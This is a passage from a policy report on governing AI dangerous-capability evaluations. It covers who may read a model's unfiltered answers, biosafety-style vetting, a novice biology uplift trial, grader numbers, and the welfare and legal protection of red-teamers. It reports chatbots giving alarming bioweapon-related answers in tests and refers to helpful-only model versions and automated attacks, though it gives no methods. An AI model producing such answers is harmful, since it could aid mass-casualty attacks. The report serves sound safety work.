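| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Complete threat models, detailed methods and detailed results |
| Those responsible for reducing the risk, mainly the developer and sometimes government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private question sets |

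By default, the guidance allows information to be shared more widely only when there is high confidence that this is safe. Details of a weakness can be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted developers to publish elicitation methods, but there was no consensus, so the guidance restricts these methods to trusted networks.

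Some of the categories depend on the result. For example, a report would normally name the model, but should leave the name out if the test found a weakness that could seriously increase the risk. But readers will notice the omission. If a developer publishes full details of nine tests and only a vague paragraph about the tenth, anyone can guess which model to attack. Developers could reduce this problem by deciding before each test what the public report will contain and keeping to the same format whatever the result.

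The tiers apply to a finished evaluation, and the Forum gives no guidance on who may attend the session, who should grade or when to delete transcripts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) has a similar gap. It explains that government testers received several versions of Anthropic's models, from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and live classifier scores. They used helpful-only versions to score harmful output precisely. Somebody must have read and stored that output, but Anthropic doesn't say who or how they were vetted.

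System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, generally focus on scores and methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent ones with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, and argues that more detail would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. A developer could also safely state how many people read unredacted answers, what checks they passed, how many graders marked each answer and how long the company keeps the transcripts.

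### Borrowing from biology laboratories

Biology laboratories have spent decades working out who may handle dangerous material, and AI testers could copy much of what they do. American institutions that receive federal money for certain genetic research need an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews experiments before they start. The University of Kansas Medical Center's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) Committee Membership* quotes the existing guidelines, which require at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution.

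The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of this research, proposed a replacement in its August 2026 *Request for Comment*. The draft keeps those numbers and adds more detail. Members may not help to approve a project they work on or have a financial interest in, though they may answer the committee's questions about it. An approval lasts at most three years, and researchers need a new one before making any change that could affect the risk. The committee must publish its minutes and incident reports, with redactions where necessary.

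The draft also requires institutions that do the most hazardous work to have a biological safety officer, who votes on the committee. The officer inspects laboratories, investigates incidents, gives advice, and reports serious problems to the committee and the institution. The listed duties do not include stopping an experiment, so an AI laboratory that copied the role would have to add the authority to stop tests.

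The rules are stricter for "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins that the US government restricts because of the threat they pose. Each organisation that holds them must appoint a responsible official, whom the government approves after a security check. The eCFR requires this person to have the authority to act for the organisation and to be physically present so that they can respond to incidents. Organisations may also appoint a deputy, but in one inspection the official and the deputy admitted that they were sometimes both out of town, according to training material from the Federal Select Agent Program. An AI laboratory with only two people cleared to read its nuclear transcripts could easily have the same problem.

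Everyone with access to select agents needs government approval, which they must renew at least every three years. For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the employer must also assess whether each person is suitable and keep doing so while they have access. Staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might make the work unsafe. People who work unescorted with the smallpox virus need a Top Secret clearance.

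The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests checking a candidate's work, education, criminal record and references, and weighing the good against the bad. An old minor offence matters less than an attempt to hide it. The guidance suggests looking further into supervisors, including complaints from their staff and how long people stay in their teams. AI laboratories should copy these extra checks, because someone supervising a test run can pressure others to share a transcript or keep quiet about a leak.

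The Irish Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have programmes to vet users who want access to advanced capabilities. People who test models with reduced safeguards may see more dangerous material than these users, so they need checks at least as thorough. But unless the work is classified, a private laboratory can't normally ask the government to approve its graders, as it could for people who handle anthrax.

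Rules about people carry over to text fairly well. Rules about objects carry over badly:

| Rule for select agents or biosafety | Usefulness for dangerous text |
|---|---|
| An official with authority, and a deputy | High, provided that at least one is always available |
| A committee that includes outsiders | High, though most members should see only a summary of the answers |
| Suitability checks and reports from colleagues | High, since people are the main route for a leak |
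| Access to files according to role | High, and the laboratory should remove access when the role ends |
| A drill at least once a year | High, for example with a harmless transcript that someone has "leaked" |
| An escort for cleaners and repair staff | Moderate, since the nearest equivalent is supervising outside IT staff |
| A full inventory when a lead researcher leaves | Low, because counting files reveals nothing about copies or memories |
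| Barriers that delay a thief until guards arrive, ideally within 15 minutes | Low, because copying a text file takes less than a second |

Copying a transcript is harder to notice than stealing a vial, because nothing goes missing, and the copy can't be recovered the way a vial might be. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case because little of the information was still secret.

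An AI laboratory should put most of its effort into limiting who reads the model's dangerous answers. After a leak, it can still revoke access, warn the authorities and block the prompts that produced the leaked answer. It should avoid publicly confirming that the recipe would work.

### A trial with harmless substitutes

Testers can avoid much of the problem by measuring a dangerous skill with safe materials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models without safety classifiers as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

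Screening focused mainly on inexperience and safety. Volunteers had to be adults who knew enough English to follow written safety rules and had no more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant techniques. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't complete the safety training or refused to follow the rules. The eligibility criteria do not include a background check, which seems reasonable because the cells had tested negative for human pathogens and the bacteria and virus don't cause disease. The researchers also made the tasks biologically unrelated so that participants could not combine their results into something dangerous.

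The participants could still have asked an unfiltered model about something more dangerous. They could use the models only on the study's devices, during four-hour sessions at the laboratory, and software recorded what they did. The researchers blocked email, messaging and posting on forums to prevent outside help. This would also have made it harder to send out a dangerous answer.

The AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, and participants attended 37 sessions on average, which makes roughly 65,000 prompts. Checking all those conversations would have taken one person nearly 1,100 hours at a minute per answer. It would also have revealed who had AI, which most of the staff were not supposed to know in case it influenced their assessments. Only two coordinators knew, and they collected the samples but had no part in designing the study or judging the results. A similar trial that had someone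 read conversations for danger would have to keep that person away from the assessments too.

An ethics board approved the trial, and the researchers thank a biosafety committee. A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two of the funders each had a seat on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members may prefer reassuring results. The funders had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial.

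In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% with the internet. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI users were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit, even from the models of mid-2025, and newer models may help more.

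Safe materials also limited what the trial could show. Participants didn't have to obtain supplies, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. An AI laboratory that needs such an estimate will probably still have to let a few vetted experts read real answers.

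### Secrecy against scrutiny

Limiting who can attend a session also excludes people who might notice a mistake. In April 2026 David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the New York Times about a chatbot that had given him alarming answers during a test. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that the company added safeguards, but that he thought them insufficient. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded to reports from Relman and other testers by saying that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. The public can't judge who is right, because the evidence is text that nobody should publish. A vetted expert with no ties to either side could read the transcripts and publish only a verdict.

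The choice of how many people should read an answer depends on a few quantities. Let w be the chance that the first grader's subject has been misjudged by the test, so that the result is wrong, and p the chance that a reader fails to notice. As before, r is the correlation between two readers' misses. Let q be the chance that a reader leaks the answer, M the harm from acting on a wrong result, and L the harm from a leak. A second reader is worth having when

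w · p(1−p)(1−r) · M > q · L.

Suppose that 10% of results are wrong, each reader misses 30% of the errors, the correlation r between readers' misses is 0.5, and each added reader brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a leak. The left side is then 0.0105M and the right side is 0.001L, so a second reader is worthwhile unless a leak would be more than about ten times as harmful as a wrong result. If the second reader comes from a different background and r falls to 0, that threshold rises to 21 times. For a third independent reader, it drops to about six times, because each new reader catches fewer errors but adds the same risk of a leak.

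These numbers are guesses, but they help with the most important case. If a wrong result would lead a developer to release a model that gives the recipe to anyone who asks, M could be as large as L or larger, and one reader would be too few. Two or three readers with different training would be a sensible default. If the developer doesn't plan to release the model, a wrong result does less harm, and using just one reader is easier to justify.

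How much a developer should publish also depends on the result. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts think developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, because outsiders need to be able to check a reassuring claim, and failed answers usually contain less dangerous information than successful ones. When a model does have the ability, the developer can publish the overall level of risk and restrict the details to people who need them.

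Governments could provide more of the vetted readers. In 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Such a lab could employ experts who work for neither the developer nor its contractors. But up to two thirds of its resources may come from companies whose models it could be asked to judge, so its graders should be able to publish a verdict without those companies' approval.

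## Looking after the people who do the testing

Letting only a few people read a model's dangerous answers protects the public, but those people then have to read all of them. Chemical and biological tests produce mostly dry, technical material, while tests on violence, sexual abuse or extremism produce upsetting output, and the testers have to keep asking for more of it.

### How the work does harm

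Repeated exposure to violent, sexual or hateful material can contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which distressing memories keep returning and the person stays on edge. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) notes that the American diagnostic manual accepts repeated work-related exposure through a screen as a possible cause.

Red-teamers also have to think and write like attackers. A tester may first have to study a hateful group to learn how its members talk, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that producing harmful material can hurt people in ways that viewing it does not, because testers may feel guilty or start to wonder what their skill reveals about them. It cites an experiment in which volunteers who gave electric shocks to a virtual woman showed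 physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text. The experiment measured stress at the time, so it doesn't show whether such work causes lasting illness.

Agents add another burden, because an operator may start a run that ends up attacking a stranger. Nobody seems to have studied how this affects operators, but doctors who make mistakes are a reasonable comparison. Waterman and colleagues (2007) surveyed 3,171 doctors in the United States and Canada. After errors, 61% became more anxious about making another and 42% had trouble sleeping. Only 10% thought health organisations supported them adequately. After an incident, a laboratory should therefore check on the operator as well as the victims, and keep its conversation with the operator separate from the investigation.

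### Staff, contractors and volunteers

How well testers are protected depends heavily on how they are employed. Full-time staff usually have sick pay, health cover and a manager who knows them. Contractors may have none of these. Pendse and colleagues describe a content moderator who had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see her psychiatrist. Contractors may also keep quiet about distress because they want the next contract.

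Volunteers and students can usually leave more easily, but they may get little help afterwards. In *Going PLACES* (2026), student testers tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures. The organisers warned them about distressing content, let them drop out without consequences and gave them a list of outside support services. These steps are sensible, but testers who need treatment may still have to pay for it themselves.

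The most junior people may do the most unpleasant work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red-teaming. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. A laboratory should give everyone who does the same task the same protection, whatever their contract says, and a developer that hires a contractor should pay for that protection.

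### What researchers know about red-teamers

The evidence on red-teamers is thin and mostly qualitative. In 2024, Zhang, Milton and colleagues wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that few researchers, if any, had studied red-teaming itself. Their paper proposed a workshop to start that research and reported no findings. Pendse and colleagues also had no sample, and reasoned by analogy from actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators.

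For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with harmful content, interviewed 22 and held workshops with 14. Only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red-teaming. Pendse and colleagues cite research by Zhang's team in which red-teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and guilt, and felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job. Interviews like these can show that a problem exists but can't measure how common it is.

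Most companies in the study by Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Another said that managers moved men who disliked testing for pornography to other work and gave the task to women, whom the managers considered more stable. That account comes mainly from one employee, but any team that lets people refuse a task without checking who does it instead could face the same risk.

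For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues asked 20 South Koreans from universities outside Seoul, whose graduates face prejudice, to spend 45 minutes making chatbots produce stereotypes about people like themselves. Participants' distress and negative mood were sharply higher after the session than before it, while their self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling that their future might not turn out well, but 14 said the session was too short.

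The study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from the effort of a demanding task or from being watched. The researchers measured distress immediately afterwards, and nobody later reported that it had lasted. Testers attacking a model on a subject unrelated to their own lives might react less strongly. In Anthropic's 2022 study of paid online workers, which Pendse and colleagues mention, red-teamers felt positive about the work. But people who disliked it could have stopped taking part, so that result may also be unrepresentative.

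### Evidence from content moderators

Researchers have studied larger groups of content moderators, though their estimates of distress vary a lot. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey led by Ruth Spence in which 93% of moderators had moderate to severe distress. Gauthier and colleagues cite another survey from her team in which 53% had clinical distress.

Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 166 moderators, mostly outside the United States, and compared 19 American moderators with 26 people who labelled data or provided technical support. Everyone completed questionnaires, and the Americans also had clinical interviews.

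| | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire suggests PTSD | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| Questionnaire suggests depression | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Interview finds current PTSD | No interview | 1 of 19 | 0 of 26 |
| Interview finds a current mood disorder | No interview | 3 of 19 | 0 of 26 |

The estimated rate of PTSD among the American moderators is five times as high from the questionnaires as from the interviews. Questionnaires also pick up people who have symptoms but don't meet the full definition, so a laboratory shouldn't treat a high score as a diagnosis. The differences between the two American groups on these questionnaires were not statistically significant.

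The interviews found that moderators were more likely to have a current mood disorder, but only three people had one. The researchers' test gave a p-value of 0.04, while Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.07. Moderators also had more severe PTSD symptoms on average, but part of that gap comes from the method, because interviewers rated these symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma, which meant all 19 moderators and one person in the comparison group. More strikingly, 11 of the 19 moderators had suffered major depression in the past, compared with 7 of the other 26 people. Nobody assessed the moderators before they took the job, so some may have been depressed before they started.

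Content moderators probably see more graphic material than most people who test for weapons or hacking skills, so their rates of illness may overstate the danger to those testers. But moderators rarely have to invent the material or take responsibility for an AI agent's actions.

Courts have dealt with the same problem. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American content moderators, without admitting wrongdoing. More than 10,000 current and former moderators could claim at least $1,000 each, and more if they had a diagnosis. Facebook also agreed to provide counselling and to show videos in black and white with the sound off by default. YouTube settled a similar case for about $4.3 million in 2022. In January 2024 a Barcelona court ruled that a moderator's psychological illness was a work injury.

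In Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and its contractor. The diagnoses became public in December 2024. People who join a lawsuit are more likely to be ill than those who don't, so we can't infer the rate among all moderators from that number. The diagnoses do show that severe illness can affect many people in one workforce.

### Protections before and during a session

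Informed consent means telling people what they may see before they agree to take part. Kim and colleagues put a warning in the recruitment notice, explained the risks again at the start and excluded seven applicants whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. No study seems to have tested whether such warnings prevent harm to red-teamers, but they are worth giving because people have a right to know. A useful warning describes the worst likely material and how often it will appear, since "sensitive content" could mean anything from swearing to child abuse.

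Testers need to be able to refuse a topic without penalty. They should not have to give a reason, because it may be something that happened to them or their family. Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped, and one participant finished ten minutes early. Nobody has measured how much the right to refuse helps.

Time limits are harder to judge. Gauthier and colleagues found no reliable link between daily hours of distressing content and illness, but most of their moderators worked with it for about four hours a day or less. Because the hours varied so little, the study couldn't show whether eight would be worse. The researchers still recommend limits. A laboratory might reasonably start with two hours a day, which is below the average in both groups of moderators, and adjust. Testers shouldn't set the limit alone, since most of Kim's participants wanted to continue right after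 their distress had risen.

Rotation moves people to other work for days or weeks. Whether it reduces the total harm depends on how harm grows with exposure. Suppose a test requires 20 hours of reading, which one person could do alone or four people could split equally. If harm is proportional to hours, the total is the same either way. If harm grows with the square of the hours, splitting the work cuts the total to a quarter, from 20² = 400 units to 4 × 5² = 100. But if the first few hours cause most of the harm, splitting the work increases the total. Nobody knows which pattern applies to red-teamers. Rotation at least stops one person from bearing all the harm, which is fairer and probably prevents the most severe cases. It suits violent material better than weapon recipes, because each new reader of a recipe could leak it.

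The evidence for altering images is better. Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) found that greyscale images reduced the emotional impact on working moderators, but that reviewers found fully blurred images difficult to use. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) let online workers reveal only the parts of a blurred image they needed to see, which lowered the emotional impact without making them slower or less accurate. Both studies measured short-term feelings, not illness. Testers of image and video models should have these tools switched on by default. Text is harder to soften, though software could hide the worst passages until a grader chooses to open them.

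### Support during and after the work

Talking to colleagues seems to help. Pendse and colleagues report that, in a survey by Spence's team, moderators who did so were less distressed. Having mental health services available was also linked to lower distress, but using them was not. The people who use these services may be the most distressed to begin with, so this doesn't mean that counselling fails.

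The evidence for formal peer support is weaker than its popularity suggests. Greenberg and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 12 Royal Navy warships to receive either no programme or one that trained sailors to recognise and support struggling colleagues. The programme made no significant difference to mental health, but the crews had experienced little trauma, so it had little to prevent.

Secrecy makes support harder to arrange. A red-teamer may have signed an agreement not to discuss the test, and some of what they read could be too dangerous to share. The agreement should state that testers may always describe how the work affects them. For the few who can't do this without revealing dangerous details, the laboratory should have a counsellor with the same clearance. Pendse and colleagues also suggest written exercises for people who don't want to talk about what they saw, and actors'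 routines for stepping out of a role. Nobody appears to have tested either on red-teamers.

Support should continue after the contract ends. Kim and colleagues gave participants contact details for free counselling for one week, which may be enough after one short testing session but not after months of testing. A 2009 review by Smid and colleagues found that about a quarter of PTSD cases began at least six months after the trauma. A developer could pay for counselling for a year and contact former testers at one month and six months, since a distressed person may not ask for help.

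### Why one compulsory debriefing is a bad idea

Gathering everyone after a disturbing session to describe what they saw and felt may not help them and could do harm. Rose and colleagues (2002) reviewed 15 trials of single-session psychological debriefing for the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. Debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. In one trial that followed people for a year, those who had been debriefed had about 2.5 times the odds of PTSD. The reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

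Most of the people in these trials had been through a single event, such as an accident, and were debriefed individually. The results may not apply exactly to a team that reads upsetting text every week, and they aren't evidence against a technical review of the session or an informal chat between colleagues. But they don't support making a shaken tester relive the session in front of a manager.

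Britain's health guidance body, NICE, advises against psychological debriefing. It recommends monitoring people with milder symptoms and seeing them again within a month, and offering trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy to people with more serious symptoms. For a test team, this means offering practical help and time off straight away, checking on everyone a few weeks later, and having a therapist available for those who still have symptoms.

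A small distraction may also help. Iyadurai and colleagues (2018) asked accident patients in an emergency department to recall the accident briefly and then play the computer game Tetris. These patients had 62% fewer intrusive memories over the next week than patients who did another task. The method is cheap and worth testing on red-teamers, though having a few bad memories after an accident differs from reading disturbing material for months.

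### What the supervisor should notice and what to leave alone

The run supervisor sees testers every day and may notice strain before they mention it. Pendse and colleagues borrow a checklist from journalism that covers behaviour, emotions, beliefs and physical symptoms. A tester may miss deadlines, drink more, become tearful, decide the work is pointless or sleep badly. Any one of these signs alone means little, but a change from how the person usually behaves is a good reason for a private conversation.

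Training can help managers do this. Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned managers in an Australian fire service to take a mental health course either immediately or later. Over the next six months, work-related sick leave fell slightly among the staff of trained managers and rose slightly among the others. The difference was barely statistically significant, but the course took only four hours.

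Supervisors shouldn't receive details of anyone's health, because they also judge people's performance. Content moderators have avoided company counsellors for fear that their employer would find out. Warner and colleagues (2011) asked American soldiers returning from Iraq to fill in an anonymous survey as well as the army's normal health form. Reports of depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as common on the anonymous survey. A laboratory whose managers collect welfare reports with names attached could therefore miss most cases.

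Testers would do better to speak to a welfare lead outside the test team. The welfare lead tells the supervisor only what has to change, for example that someone should not be assigned violent material for two weeks. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that software could ask moderators to rate their distress and show each moderator's answers only to that moderator.

Confidential counselling conflicts with the suitability checks described in the previous section, under which staff with access to the most dangerous pathogens must report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. Staff may avoid seeing a therapist if they might lose their clearance for it. The laboratory should state in writing that treatment alone never counts against anyone, and that counsellors will break confidence only if there is a serious risk that someone will be harmed.

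### What automation removes and what it leaves

Having AI models write the attacks would spare people much of the role-playing, such as arguing like a terrorist. People would also read fewer ordinary failed attempts, since software can discard refusals.

When attacks are automated, someone still has to judge the ones that succeed. Suppose a team holds 500 conversations with a model each week and reads them all. If an automated attacker holds 50,000 and software flags the most alarming 2%, the team has 1,000 to read, twice as many as before, and nearly all of them may be unpleasant. The team can avoid this by reading only a random sample of the flagged conversations, but then it might miss a rare and serious failure.

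People also have to label examples to train the software. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues compared this to the chicken and the egg, because people must look at harmful content to build the tools that would protect them from it. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes how automating routine data labelling leaves people with more of the complex and sensitive tasks. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement, partly so that testers can keep developing their skills.

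Automation is still worthwhile if the laboratory tracks how much disturbing material its staff still have to read. A useful measure is how many disturbing outputs each person reads in a week, including graders and the reviewers who open alerts. If that number rises after the team automates its attacks, the testers are no safer.

### Legal protection

Testers can break the law by doing their job. Generating sexual images of children is a crime in many countries even when the aim is to make a model safer, and in 2025 US federal law had no exception for red-teamers. That November the UK government proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can generate such images. Testers should refuse to run such a test until they have written confirmation that the law allows it.

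Volunteers who test public models without permission face other risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) warns that developers could suspend their accounts or sue them, and asks companies to promise not to do so when researchers act in good faith. Employees are in a stronger position, but the police could still question the person who launched a run if an agent breaks into a real company. The employer should promise in writing to pay for the legal defence of anyone who kept to the permit.

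Protection for people who report unsafe practice depends on where they work, what they report and how they are employed:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers from AI and breaches of the act |
| EU whistleblower directive, extended to the AI Act in August 2026 | Employees, contractors, volunteers and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act |
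| US Occupational Safety and Health Act | Most private-sector employees | Unsafe working conditions |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many agency workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to health and safety |

The California law fits dangerous-capability testing closely, but it sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. A single incident must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A tester who complains that colleagues are having nightmares would need to rely on general employment law instead. The California law protects the developer's employees, so it may not cover a contractor or an assessor from METR working inside Anthropic. The EU directive covers more kinds of worker.

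Under the US workplace safety act, an employee who suffers retaliation usually has only 30 days to complain to the government. Someone who is unwell, or unsure whether a confidentiality agreement lets them speak, could easily miss that deadline.

Agreements can keep people quiet even when the law would protect them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. A tester's contract should state that no confidentiality term prevents them from reporting a danger to a regulator, seeing a doctor or taking legal advice. It should also name someone outside the test team who will receive reports.
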